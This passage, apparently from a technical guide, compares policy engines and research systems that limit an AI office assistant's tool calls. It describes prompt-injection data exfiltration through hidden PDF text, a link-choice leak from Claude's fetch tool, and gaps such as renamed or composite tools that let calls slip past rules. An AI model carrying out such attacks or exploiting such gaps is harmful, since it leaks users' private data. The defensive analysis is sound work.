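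Docker fills in the defaults for MCP's own annotations, so a forbid rule for destructive tools also applies to a tool without destructiveHint. The rule still has to check readOnlyHint first. But if a forbid rule depends on an argument that is missing from the call, the rule doesn't match and the call can go ahead.

The corrected rule isn't fully portable either. Redpanda omits attributes whose value is false, so a test for "present and false" never succeeds there. A forbid rule whose only exception depends on that test would block everything.

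### AgentCore Policy and ToolHive

The Policy feature of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, applies Cedar rules to tool calls. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the rules belong to a policy engine that a customer attaches to a gateway, which checks each request before allowing access to a tool.

In AgentCore each tool is an action. AWS's *Policy Integration Examples* gives the format of the action's name, which joins the name of the gateway's target to the name of the tool. The sample rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* names a refund tool, a user and a maximum amount:

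```cedar
when { principal.hasTag("username") &&
       principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
       context.input.amount < 500 };
```

Refunds are required to be "limited to $500 or less", but the rule blocks a refund of exactly $500. The error is harmless here, but it shows how easily a rule can differ from the sentence it came from, even in a vendor's own documentation.

For the office assistant, an AgentCore administrator could permit the three reading tools, send_mail and move_to_trash by name, permit place_order up to a certain amount, and write no rule for delete_file. With eight tools, this is probably clearer than using labels. AWS's *Schema constraints* also explains that AWS generates the schema from the gateway's list of tools. Rules must pass validation against this schema, which catches misspelled tool names. With 300 tools, however, a list of names needs constant updating.

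ToolHive, an open-source platform from the company Stacklok for running MCP servers, lets rules use the labels. Its *Authorization policy reference* lists the four MCP annotations among a tool's attributes, alongside the call's arguments. ToolHive takes the annotations from the server's list of tools, so an agent can't change them by adding a false one to its call. It also shows the agent only the tools that the rules permit.

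Until March 2026, the annotations "were never reaching" the part of ToolHive that makes decisions, according to a message accompanying a change to its code (reproduced by Coveralls, 2026). Before then, a rule permitting only tools marked read-only would have permitted nothing, and a rule forbidding destructive tools would have had no destructiveHint to read.

Stacklok's *Enforcing MCP tool annotation policies with Cedar* offers ready-made sets of rules. The "safe tools" set permits a tool if it is read-only, or if it is both non-destructive and closed. If the eight tools were annotated according to MCP's definitions, the office assistant could call search_web, read_mail and list_files. The second condition permits no additional tools, because all five tools that make changes are destructive or open. The assistant couldn't move a file to the trash or email a colleague, but it could still send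 confidential plans to a search engine.

A company can fill some of these gaps with its own labels. ToolHive accepts a file that attaches extra attributes to tools, which could include permanentLoss and spendsMoney. But the file identifies each tool by name, so a tool loses these labels if its name changes, which is the same problem that arose with remove_file. MCP's annotations survive a change of name because the server sends them with the tool.

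ToolHive can't pass a list to Cedar, only the fact that the argument was present, so if send_mail takes its recipients as a list, no rule can compare them with the company's domain. ToolHive also lets administrators combine several steps into a composite tool, and it doesn't check the steps as separate calls. A forbid rule for everything on one server therefore doesn't stop a permitted composite tool from using that server. Stacklok recommends putting such restrictions in the permits instead, and its *Cedar policies* advises using forbid rules sparingly in general.

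That advice also limits the damage from skipped rules. According to Stacklok's documentation, ToolHive treats an evaluation error as a denial. But the examples given are all permit rules, and skipping a permit leads to a denial anyway unless another permit matches, so they don't show what happens when a forbid rule causes an error. A company that relies on a forbid rule in ToolHive should first test it on a tool without labels.

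### Progent and AgentSpec

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy language designed specifically for agents. Its rules allow or forbid a named tool, with conditions on the tool's arguments. Each rule has a priority, so a permission can override a prohibition, which is not possible in Cedar. A rule can also specify what happens after a refusal. The system can end the run, ask the user (a result Cedar lacks) or return a message so that the agent can try something else. Developers or users write the rules, or a language model generates them from the task.

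The April 2025 version of the paper reported that Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 41.2 percent to 2.2 percent. A revised version later that year reported a success rate of zero.

*AgentSpec* (2025), by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, divides a rule into a trigger, a check and a response. The trigger is an event, such as when the agent is about to use a certain tool. The check is a function in ordinary code. The response can be to stop, ask the user, take a different action or have the model reconsider. For the office assistant, a rule could trigger on place_order, check whether the total is above 50 dollars and, if so, ask the user.

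The check is ordinary code, so it can look up a label, a price or anything else a programmer can reach. This makes AgentSpec more flexible than Cedar, but somebody has to write and test each function, and none of Cedar's proofs apply to AgentSpec. In March 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that AgentSpec prevented over 90 percent of unsafe runs by coding agents and all hazardous actions in tests with simulated household robots.

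These results are encouraging for checking calls outside the model, but they provide little evidence about labels. Progent's rules refer to tools by name, and both teams tested on benchmarks whose tools stayed the same. In an office, providers rename and add tools, and the table shows what happens when they do.

| System | How a rule finds a tool | After a rename | When a new tool appears |
|---|---|---|---|
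| AgentCore Policy | By name | Permits and forbids for the old name no longer match | Refused unless a broader permit covers it |
| ToolHive, MCP annotations | By label | Rules still apply | Rules apply if the provider set the label |
| ToolHive, company's own labels | By label, attached by name | The label is lost | No label until the company adds one |
| Docker, MCP annotations | By label, with defaults | Rules still apply | Counts as destructive unless labelled otherwise |
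| Progent | By name | Refused by default | Refused by default |
| AgentSpec | By the event in the trigger, often a named tool | A trigger for the old name no longer fires, and the call runs | Runs unless a broader trigger covers it |

Rules that permit tools can refer to them by name, but rules that forbid tools should use labels and treat an unlabelled tool as the worst case. If a provider renames list_files, a rule permitting it by name stops working, and someone soon notices that the assistant can't list files and fixes the rule. Renaming a forbidden tool produces no such error, because the tool will run if another rule permits it.

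Permits that depend on labels have the opposite weakness. If a provider wrongly marks a new tool as read-only, the rule permits it on the day it appears, before anyone at the company has looked at it. Stacklok presents this automatic permission as an advantage, because safe tools added later need no change to the rules.

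## Limits on sequences and combinations of actions

Suppose the office assistant opens a message from the personnel department that contains everyone's salaries, and then writes to a supplier about a delivery. The user wants to allow both actions. The limit "Nothing leaves the company" is broken only if salaries end up in the message to the supplier. A rule on read_mail could prevent that only by blocking the assistant's access to the mailbox. A rule on send_mail can check the recipient and the text, but the call doesn't show where the text came from.

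Such a leak doesn't require an attacker. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests agents connected to several MCP servers. It describes how an agent that faithfully carries out its task can copy passwords and other credentials from one system into another, using read and write permissions that are harmless on their own.

### Private data, untrusted content and outside communication

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that are dangerous together: the agent has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can communicate externally. An attacker can then use prompt injection to make the agent fetch the private data and send it out.

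| Condition | MCP annotation | Proposed label | Tools of the office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | None | sensitiveHint, privateHint | read_mail, list_files, run_query |
| Untrusted content | openWorldHint, in part | openWorldHint on results | search_web, read_mail |
| Outside communication | openWorldHint, in part | egressHint | search_web, send_mail, place_order |

The egressHint label comes from a discussion among MCP developers in March 2026, and the other proposed labels are part of SEP-1913. The search_web tool belongs in the last row even though it only reads, because a search query can contain private data. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Abi Raghuram showed in September 2025 that hidden text in a PDF could make Notion's agent put a customer list into a web search.

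The two mail tools alone meet all three conditions, because anyone can write to the mailbox. A host that checked only which tools are present would therefore have to reject the office assistant before its first call. Willison advises users to avoid the combination, and he considers outside communication the easiest part to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, does this by limiting outgoing network requests. But removing outside communication would stop the office assistant from writing to suppliers, leaving it of little use.

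### Marking the session

A less drastic approach is to record what the agent has done so far. After a call with a certain label runs, the host marks the session and applies tighter rules to later calls. One example from Model Context Protocol is blocking open-world tools in any session that has accessed private data.

Firefox has code for such marks in Smart Window, a feature in which a model can call tools. The code uses two marks, one for private data and one for untrusted input, which the program can set but never clear. If the model requests several calls at once, new marks take effect only after all of those calls have finished. Even if an agent requests read_mail and send_mail together, the outgoing message can't contain anything from the mail being read, because the model writes both calls before it receives that mail.

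The host or the gateway has to store the marks. The current revision of MCP no longer has a session that ties calls together. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a pattern for keeping information across calls, in which a tool creates an identifier and the model passes it back in later calls. This pattern would be a poor way to keep security marks, because a hijacked model could leave them out.

SEP-1913 would put labels on the results of calls and specify how a session accumulates them. Algis Dumbris's blog post on tool annotations (2026) summarizes the proposal's three rules:

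- Sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall.
- Labels that are true or false combine by union, so one true value makes the mark true from then on.
- Attribution accumulates, so the session keeps a list of every source.

In symbols, with s for sensitivity, b for any true-or-false label and A for the set of sources:

```
s_new = max(s_session, s_result)
b_new = b_session OR b_result
A_new = A_session ∪ A_result
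```

Suppose the company adds a rule that no data may leave the company once the session is marked private. Here are five calls from one morning.

| Call | Labels on the result | Session marks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. search_web, for chair reviews | Low sensitivity, outside content, source: web | Low, outside content, sources: web |
| 2. read_mail, the canteen menu | Low, source: canteen | Low, outside content, sources: web, canteen |
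| 3. read_mail, the salary list | High, private, source: personnel | High, private, outside content, sources: web, canteen, personnel |
| 4. list_files, the folder of company logos | Low, source: file server | High, private, outside content, sources: all four |
| 5. send_mail, asking a supplier for a delivery date | None, because the rule refuses the call | Unchanged |

The message in the fifth call contains nothing about salaries, and the rule would have allowed it before the assistant opened the salary list. The web search from the first call would now fail too. An assistant that handles mail all day will probably have a fully marked session within minutes, and from then on the rule simply bans outside mail and web searches.

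The company could have the host ask the user instead of refusing, but frequent prompts provide little protection. Willison describes an Anthropic test in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval prompts, and only 13.6 percent refused it.

There are several ways to reduce the over-restriction:

- *Labels for single items.* SEP-1913 allows these for mixed results, according to Morrow. If a mailbox search returns 20 messages and one is confidential, the host could withhold that one and leave the session unmarked.
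- *A narrower definition of outgoing calls.* In grith's *Taint tracking*, the documentation of a security product, a command that can reach the network counts as outgoing only if it has a destination. Asking such a program for its version number is harmless.
- *Expiry.* grith's marks also lapse after an hour. This is riskier, because the salary list may still be in the model's context.
- *Separate sessions.* The assistant could handle personnel matters in one conversation and suppliers in another. This costs the user some convenience, but it requires no new labels.

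Marks can also be too lax. They come from the results of calls, so if the user types "redundancy terms Leeds office" and the assistant's first call is a search for it, the session has no private mark when the search runs. Exempting internal mail can also expose data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents email the user's own inbox without approval, but those messages could contain images from outside websites. Willison explains that loading the images when the user opened a message could send data to an attacker.

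### Rules for a whole task in Sapien

A session mark shows that the agent has read something private, but not whether the next message contains it. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, present a policy engine of the same name that checks the order of calls and the values that pass between them. It works like this:

1. Before the agent starts, a model writes a policy for the task. It reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so text planted in the mailbox can't influence it.
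2. Sapien turns the policy into an automaton, a set of states connected by permitted calls.
3. When the agent proposes a call, Sapien checks whether any permitted sequence continues with that call and those arguments. If none does, Sapien refuses and tells the agent which condition failed.

The policy is a regular expression, a notation that programmers normally use for patterns in text, with tool calls in place of letters.

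```
a . b       a, then b
a + b       a or b
a*          a any number of times
a+          a at least once
a || b      both, with their steps in any mixture
a@x         store the arguments and result of a as x
defer(g)    a part of the policy to be written later
```

Suppose the user says, "Ask whoever sent us the chair quote when they can deliver." A policy for this task could look as follows.

```python
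(read_mail@mails)+ . send_mail(
    recipients=PREDICATE(sent_the_quote),
    text=PREDICATE(only_asks_for_date),
    attachments=[])

def sent_the_quote(recipients):
    senders = [m["sender"] for call in mails for m in call.result
               if "chair quote" in m["subject"].lower()]
    return len(recipients) == 1 and recipients[0] in senders

def only_asks_for_date(text):
    return verify_with_ai(
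        "Does this message only ask for a delivery date?", text)
```

The assistant may read any number of messages and then send one. It can open the salary list first and still write to the supplier, because the conditions apply to the outgoing message. The policy needs the line about attachments because Sapien doesn't restrict arguments that the policy leaves out. Without that line, the assistant could attach the salary list.

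Under the first condition, a stranger can become a permitted recipient by sending a message with "chair quote" in the subject line. Tiffany and colleagues describe the same problem with a request to "reply to Bob" when the inbox has mail from two Bobs.

The second condition uses verify_with_ai, which sends a model a yes-or-no question. The model receives only the values it needs to answer, but planted text can still cause a wrong answer. The other conditions would still apply, so the agent could send the wrong text, but only to a permitted recipient.

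Deferred parts are for tasks whose details the agent finds along the way, such as "do everything on my to-do list". The first policy permits only fetching the list. Sapien then has the model write the rest of the policy from the list's contents. If an attacker can edit the list, the new rules will permit the attacker's tasks as well.

### How much Sapien prevents

Tiffany and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which an attacker controls the agent completely and verify_with_ai always returns "yes". They then checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They compared Sapien with a list of permitted tools that a model writes for each task. The ranges cover four models from Google and Anthropic.

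| | No policy | List of permitted tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks ruled out, AgentDojo | 0% | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Attacks ruled out, Toolathlon, 20 tasks | 0% | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |
| Attacks ruled out, Toolathlon, all 108 tasks (one model) | 0% | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Average time per task, AgentDojo | 12–62 s | 30–62 s | 66–144 s |
| Average time per task, Toolathlon (one model) | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

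Toolathlon is the better guide to office use because it has longer tasks and more than 600 tools, and its attacks misuse tools that the task requires. A list of permitted tools can't stop these attacks, but Sapien stopped about two thirds of them. These figures can't be compared with the near-zero attack rates for SecureGARD and Progent, because those tests counted attacks that succeeded in actual runs, where the model may not follow planted instructions even without a defence.

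More than four fifths of the attacks that remained possible depended on the meaning of text, usually text that the agent writes. For example, a hijacked assistant could include salaries in a permitted message to the right supplier. In the worst case, even Sapien doesn't fully enforce the rule "nothing leaves the company".

On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed only one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than unrestricted agents. Failures often occurred because the model that wrote the policy had no access to some of the data and got details wrong. For example, one rule required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". The delay is more noticeable than the drop in completed tasks, because writing a policy took between 43 and 100 seconds, which is long for a task as small as sending a one-line email.

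### Standing rules about order

Sapien writes new rules for each task. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that applies rules to every conversation after developers write them once for an application. One rule for a shop's customer service requires the agent to identify the customer before it opens an order, and to check that the order belongs to that customer.

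Agent-C has five basic kinds of rule. *Before* requires an earlier call, *After* requires a later one, and *Seq* requires two calls in a given order. *Forall* sets a condition on every call to a tool, and *Exists* requires at least one call that meets a condition. Agent-C checks these rules with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all be true together. Before each call runs, the solver checks whether the conversation could still end with every rule satisfied. If it could not, Agent-C has the model write a different call.

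The office could use *Before* for its spending limit, with a tool that records the user's approval:

```
Before(place_order(total = p), p > 50,
       action_confirmed(total = q), p == q)
```

An order above 50 dollars then requires an earlier approval of the same amount. But *Before* checks only that such an approval exists, so one approval of 60 dollars would cover any number of 60-dollar orders. As with the Cedar rule for spending, the host must record the approval.

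The office could negate *Seq* to forbid the assistant from sending mail to outside addresses after it has opened the personnel folder. This is in effect a session mark for two particular tools, and it is too restrictive in the same way.

| | Sapien | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | A model, for each task | Developers, for each application |
| What the rules can use | Results of earlier calls | Results of earlier calls, and data that the tools' developers make available |
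| Conditions on meaning | Yes, judged by a model | No |
| Sums over earlier calls | Yes | No operator for them |

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Agents using it followed the rules in every run and never completed a harmful task, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 without it completed 29 percent of the harmful shop tasks. The perfect compliance follows largely from the design, since a call that breaks a rule doesn't run, and it doesn't show that the rules cover everything the company wants. A more informative result is that Agent-C raised the share of ordinary shop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed within the rules from 76.5 to 80.5 percent.

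In tests with the open model Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds, compared with 333 seconds without restrictions. This 44% increase is larger than the percentage increase from Sapien on Toolathlon, but the user doesn't have to wait for a policy before the agent begins.

### Three orders of 40 dollars

The Cedar rule for spending checks each order separately, so three orders of 40 dollars would all pass. If the user meant 50 dollars a day, the gateway has to keep a running total and supply it with each request. The rule then becomes:

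```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"call_tool", resource)
when {
  resource.spendsMoney &&
  (context.approved ||
   context.spentTodayCents +
   context.quantity * context.unitPriceCents <= 5000)
};
```

The first order passes because the total is 4,000 cents. The second would bring the total to 8,000, so the engine denies the order and the host asks the user. If the user declines, the host asks the same question about the third order.

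The gateway must add each order to the total before forwarding it, and subtract it again if the shop reports that it failed. If the gateway waited for the shop's answer, an agent could place all three orders at once and each would pass, because the total would still be zero. Firefox can safely delay its marks until a batch of calls has finished, but the gateway can't delay updating the spending total. An order that times out should stay in the total until someone finds out whether it went through.

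In Sapien, the total can be computed from the stored list of earlier calls. This sketch assumes that place_order takes the full price as one argument and that the list is empty before the first order.

```python
(place_order(total=PREDICATE(within_budget))@orders)*

def within_budget(total):
    return sum(o.args["total"] for o in orders) + total <= 50
```

A Sapien policy covers a single task, so if a user made three requests with one order each, the count would start from zero each time. Sapien also refuses calls without asking the user, and Tiffany and colleagues suggest adding a separate approval step where people want one. The gateway's total is a better choice for a daily limit, and a cap on the payment account is better still for a limit that must hold across several agents.

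A limit on the number of calls is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on prices. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, includes rate limits. But a limit of three orders a day would allow an agent to place three orders for 900-dollar chairs, while blocking its fourth order if it were buying only boxes of pens.

Small disclosures can add up, just as small payments can. In July 2026, Willison reported on an attack by Ayush Paul against the tool that Claude uses to fetch web pages. The tool accepted only addresses from the user, from search results or from pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site where Claude's choice of links spelled out information letter by letter. Each fetch was within the rules, but together they gave him the user's name, home city and employer. A gateway can add up prices, but it has no comparable way to add up what a series of page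 visits discloses. Anthropic instead stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetches. Mozilla similarly limits Firefox's page-reading tool to addresses from the current tab and tabs that the user has mentioned.

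## Turning a plain sentence into rules

Someone has to decide what the user meant before a rule can be written. The Cedar rule against permanent loss allows moving a file to the trash but forbids blanking out a column of phone numbers, although the user mentioned neither. Several products and research systems now leave such decisions to a language model. This makes rules much quicker to write, but the model can choose one interpretation without anyone noticing that others were possible.

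### One sentence in six steps

Here is how a person or a model could translate "never delete anything for good".

1. *Find the action words.* The action is "delete", and "for good" narrows it. "Never" means that the engine should refuse, not ask first.
2. *Match them to labels.* "Delete" alone would suggest MCP's destructiveHint, which also covers the trash. With "for good", the closest match is the company's own permanentLoss label, for tools that remove or overwrite data the user can't restore a week later.
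3. *Settle scope and exceptions.* Somebody has to decide what "anything" includes, and whose ability to restore it counts.
4. *Write the rule.* In Cedar this is a forbid rule that refuses every tool except those marked as causing no permanent loss.
5. *Check it.* The validator catches misspelled names and wrong types. Test calls should include one to a tool without the label.
6. *Show it back.* The user looks at a few calls with their verdicts and corrects any that are wrong.

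Most of the difficulty is in the third step. In each of these cases, a sensible person could have meant either thing.

| Case | Why it might be fine | Why it might break the limit | Verdict of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant moves a contract to the trash, which empties itself after 30 days | The user has a month to restore it | The contract will disappear unless someone acts | Allow |
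| An UPDATE statement replaces every phone number with a blank | No row is deleted | The numbers are gone | Refuse |
| A DELETE statement removes a customer the day after a backup | The IT department can restore the row | The user can't | Refuse |
| The assistant deletes its own draft invitation to a lunch that was last week | Nobody needs an expired draft | "Anything" includes drafts | Refuse |

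The same user could easily be relaxed about the trash and the expired draft but strict about the phone numbers, so a choice between a "strict" and a "lenient" reading wouldn't be enough.

Limits on amounts and frequency need further details. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* advises policy writers to state the time window, the exact threshold, what the rule counts by (such as each caller or each account) and whether a failed attempt counts. Dogwood is AWS's newer policy language, which extends Cedar with conditions on earlier calls. One example rule blocks a transfer if the total for the past 12 hours would exceed 50,000 dollars. The translation adds up every attempted transfer, including blocked ones, which AWS calls the safer reading for a cap. But a single blocked attempt to transfer 60,000 dollars would then use up the whole allowance,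 and the engine would refuse every transfer for the next 12 hours. If the office assistant's spending limit worked this way, a refused order for a 900-dollar chair would also block later orders for pens.

Some sentences can't become rules. AWS's translator first splits a document into single rules and sets aside those that Dogwood can't express. "Exercise sound professional judgment" doesn't refer to any action. "Redact it before the note is stored" would require the engine to change a call, but an engine can only permit or deny one. Dogwood has no calendar of bank holidays. It also can't count across a customer's concurrent sessions, so a limit of 50 dollars a day on the office assistant wouldn't hold if the user had two chats open.

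### How often models write the wrong rule

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, tested whether models could turn a written requirement into Cedar. They checked each policy against three kinds of condition, which for the office assistant could look like this:

- *Ceiling:* the policy allows no call that causes permanent loss.
- *Floor:* the policy allows the assistant to move any file to the trash.
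- *Liveness:* the policy allows at least one order to go through.

If P is the set of calls that the policy allows, C the ceiling, F the floor and W the set of possible orders, then a correct policy satisfies:

```
F ⊆ P ⊆ C    and    P ∩ W ≠ ∅
```

A solver checks these conditions for every possible request, not a sample. The table gives the results of this check and of a related test that compared each policy with an intended one.

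| Test | Model | Valid Cedar | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE, 375 requirements | GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% |
| RAISE | Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% |
| RAISE | Qwen3.5-9B, trained for the task | 99.2% | 46.9% |
| AutoCedar, 200 requirements | GPT-6-Luna, writing the policy directly | – | 66.0% |
| AutoCedar | GPT-6-Luna with AutoCedar's checks | – | 89.0% |

The two strongest models almost never make a syntax error, yet about two thirds of their policies in the RAISE test are wrong. Most are partly right, since the models passed over 70 percent of the individual checks on average, but a single error can leave a limit unenforced.

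A typical mistake involves exceptions. Suppose the user says, "Only place orders during office hours, and ask me before you spend more than 50 dollars." A model might write:

```cedar
// Small orders during office hours
permit (principal, action == Action::"call_tool", resource)
when { resource.spendsMoney && context.officeHours &&
       context.totalCents <= 5000 };

// Larger orders after approval
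permit (principal, action == Action::"call_tool", resource)
when { resource.spendsMoney && context.approved };
```

Each rule looks reasonable, but the second doesn't limit the time, so the assistant can place an approved order at midnight. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers describe the same error in a requirement about finance managers, where an exception for the company network also removed the business-hours restriction.

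A partly trained Qwen model's success rate rose from 42.9 to 64 percent when it was shown which checks its policy had failed, with an example request where possible. Telling the model only that its policy was wrong added two points. Training on a single organization's rules helped even more. After about a thousand verified examples, the model solved 243 of 256 new cases, although few organizations have that many examples.

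The feedback depends on correct checks, which somebody has to derive from the same ambiguous sentences. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. A model writes a short condition for each sentence of the requirements, and a reviewer approves a plain-English version of it shown next to the original. The program computes floors and ceilings from the approved conditions and locks them before a model writes the policy. If a check fails, the model gets feedback on whether to tighten or loosen the policy and tries again.

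With these checks, 178 of 200 policies matched the intended one, compared with 132 when the same model wrote them directly. AutoCedar failed to finish three cases. In the other 19, the policy passed every check, but the checks were wrong. In 16 of these, the checks required the policy to allow something that the intended policy forbade. Allowing too much access is more dangerous than allowing too little, and users are less likely to notice it.

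The RAISE scores also depend on generated checks, so some policies counted as wrong may be reasonable readings of an unclear requirement. Both teams mostly used invented requirements, which Vatsa and colleagues say are more explicit than real ones. They also tried documents about hospital records, course registration and conference reviews. AutoCedar had the vocabulary to express 270 of 316 requests based on these documents, and decided 268 of them correctly. Direct generation could express 253 but decided only 109 correctly, largely because its categories of action were too broad for the hospital rules.

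A high rate of blocked calls can also hide translation errors. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had a model translate an 88-rule policy for medical records into Cedar, then replayed recorded runs of an agent. The rules blocked 94 to 100 percent of the runs in which the agent tried to write to a record, including runs on ordinary tasks. The paper presents this as wider coverage than an earlier system that enforced 23 of the rules by hand. But the two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing. If the recorded runs had no step for this, the rules would block every write, harmful or not. Mondl and colleagues measured coverage but not whether the agent could still do its job, so we can't tell from the figures whether the translation was thorough or much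 too strict.

### What formal checks can find

AWS included plain-language rule writing when Policy in AgentCore became generally available in March 2026. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes the steps. A model translates the administrator's text into Cedar, and a validator compares the result with the gateway's list of tools. An analyser then turns each rule into a mathematical formula and looks for logical errors. If either check fails, the model revises the rule.

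The analyser checks the whole set of rules again when somebody attaches them to a gateway. AWS gives these examples of errors the analyser can find.

| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that always allows | Permit a bulk discount if the quantity is at least 100 or below 100 | Every discount goes through |
| A rule that never applies | Permit a refund if the customer's tier is both gold and platinum | The rule permits nothing |
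| Rules that conflict | Permit gold refunds below 100 dollars, but forbid gold and platinum refunds below 500 | The permit has no effect |

Cedar's analysis tools can also compare two versions of a policy. In one example, a rule permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. Somebody adds a second condition so that the exception applies only to orders of more than 200 units. This shrinks the exception, so the policy now permits a discount on 73 limited-edition items, even though adding a condition looks like tightening the rule. The tools report that the new version is more permissive.

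None of these checks compares the rule with what the user wanted. Suppose a model translates "never delete anything for good" as a rule that forbids delete_file and nothing else. The rule passes the checks because it is valid, applies to some calls but not all, and contradicts no other rule. But it still lets the assistant erase every phone number by running an UPDATE statement with run_query. The analyser can't detect this because it has no information about what an UPDATE statement does or whether the user cares about phone numbers.

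An error in the vocabulary is even harder to find. In an AutoCedar example, a musician wants to let band members download her album. If the schema gives each user a role with the value "band member", members of any band can download it. Every later check uses the same schema, so a person reviewing the schema has to notice the mistake.

AWS acknowledges in the Dogwood guide that validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant", and it returns each rule next to the sentence it came from so that a person can compare them. AWS also claims that the feedback loop makes the translations much more accurate, but neither of its posts gives an error rate.

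Administrators can bypass some of the checks. By default, AWS refuses to create a policy if the analyser finds a problem, but administrators can change a setting to allow it. The model's drafts become policies only after a separate step. AWS deletes unused drafts after seven days, according to its *StartPolicyGeneration*.

Rules that depend on earlier calls can't be checked as thoroughly. According to InfoQ (2026), a set of policies that uses Dogwood's conditions on past events can no longer go through Cedar's formal analysis. A company that added a running spending total to its rules would therefore be unable to use that analysis to find contradictions or rules that allow everything. The rules would also be harder to read.

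### A model that can only narrow the policy

Another way to limit the effect of translation errors is to restrict what a wrong rule can allow. *Trident* (November 2026) has three layers of policy. An administrator writes the *root policy* by hand, and it applies to every task. For each new task, a model writes a narrower *ceiling* and, within that, a *task policy* for what the agent may currently do. The model sees the user's request, the root policy and the tool definitions, but no emails or web pages, so text planted in them can't influence the rules.

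Before the agent starts, a program checks that each layer fits inside the next. With A(P) for the set of calls that policy P allows, it requires:

```
A(task) ⊆ A(ceiling) ⊆ A(root)
```

It also checks this for sequences of calls. Suppose the office's root policy rules out permanent loss, and the user says, "Clear out the old chair quotes." If the model takes "clear out" to mean delete_file, the ceiling allows a call that the root policy forbids. The check fails, and the model gets that call back as an example and tries again. If it then allows move_to_trash for every folder instead of just the quotes, the check passes. The rule is still too broad, but the user can restore whatever the assistant moves.

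Some details, such as which caterer sent an invoice, are only available after the agent has read something, so Trident uses templates for them. A template might allow one payment of at most 5,000 dollars to an account from the company's vendor records, with the account filled in later. An email can influence which known vendor the agent pays, but it can't supply a new account number. If a call passes the root policy but not the narrower ones, Trident prompts the user to approve that exact call.

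The tests used 45 tasks, nearly all of which depend on the content of an email or other outside text. Across four models, agents with Trident completed between 54 and 74 percent of the tasks under attack. No attack succeeded when the simulated user rejected every approval request that showed the attacker's call. When the user approved everything, 3.4 to 4.8 percent succeeded, compared with 12.9 to 68.1 percent for agents without a defence. A run cost between 10 and 24 cents, several times as much as without Trident. Writing the policy took about 16 percent of the run's time for the two models measured.

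*Trident* gives no separate rate for mistranslations, but its approval requests show that the model-written policies were often too narrow. The agents asked for approval about once per run, and more than nine out of ten requests were for something the task needed. The narrowness is partly unavoidable, because the model has to write the policies before anyone has read the email. The tests counted every request as approved, so narrow rules gave the simulated user an extra click but never caused a task to fail. In a real office, they would add to the prompts that people approve without reading.

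The root policy can also have gaps. In a separate test on AgentDojo, one of 909 attacks succeeded with one of the models. The planted text was a request to visit a web page, an action the handwritten root policy allowed in every task.

Trident's model translates tasks but not standing limits. A standing limit such as "Never delete anything for good" belongs in the root policy, and a person still has to decide how it applies to the trash and the expired drafts.

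### Showing the user concrete calls

Few users can check a Cedar rule, but most can say whether the assistant should be allowed to delete a particular draft. The last of the six steps could therefore show users calls like these. In these examples, the company has split run_query into read_database and change_database, and change_database has the permanentLoss label.

| Call | Verdict | What the user might reply |
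|---|---|---|
| Move contract.pdf to the trash, where you can restore it for 30 days | Allowed | "Fine, but not contracts" |
| Delete the assistant's draft invitation to last week's lunch | Refused | "It can delete its own drafts" |
| Replace every customer's phone number with a blank | Refused | "Good" |
| Add a new customer named Okafor | Refused | "Why? That doesn't delete anything" |

The first two replies change the user's limit. The last shows that the limit was clear but the label is too coarse.

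The most useful calls to show are those for which two readings give different results, and Cedar's tools can help find them. If a model writes each reading as a rule, comparing the rules returns a request that one allows and the other refuses. AutoCedar uses such examples to correct its model. In the music case, after its developers deliberately removed one rule, the program returned an example in which a producer downloads a track under embargo. A musician could say at once whether that download should be allowed, but might struggle to say whether the embargo should apply to each way of getting access.

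Some evidence suggests that readers can work with concrete requests. Vatsa and colleagues gave 14 people an access request and two anonymous Cedar excerpts, and asked which handled the request better. Participants preferred AutoCedar's version in 82 of 98 answers and often gave sensible reasons, such as that the other version permitted too much. But choosing between two policies is easier than noticing that a single policy is wrong. AutoCedar's developers have not yet tested how well people review its intermediate conditions.

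Research on phone permissions suggests that users often ignore or misunderstand general descriptions. Android used to list an app's permissions before installation, in terms such as "full Internet access". In 2012 Felt and colleagues found that only 17 percent of participants paid attention to the list, and that 3 percent of online survey respondents answered all the comprehension questions correctly. Labels such as "destructive" or "open-world" are at least as abstract as Android's wording. A user approving a rule will probably understand it better from four example calls than from the names of its labels.

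A small set of examples can't cover every call. A user who approves all four verdicts in the table has said nothing about old versions of a document or about emptying the trash.

### Leaving the limit in words

Many developers skip the translation and write limits into a file that the agent reads. *ActPlane* (2026) examined such instruction files in 64 popular software projects and classified 64 percent of the statements as policies, meaning that they require, forbid or set conditions on an action. Like Yue's instruction to OpenClaw, these policies work only if the agent remembers and follows them.

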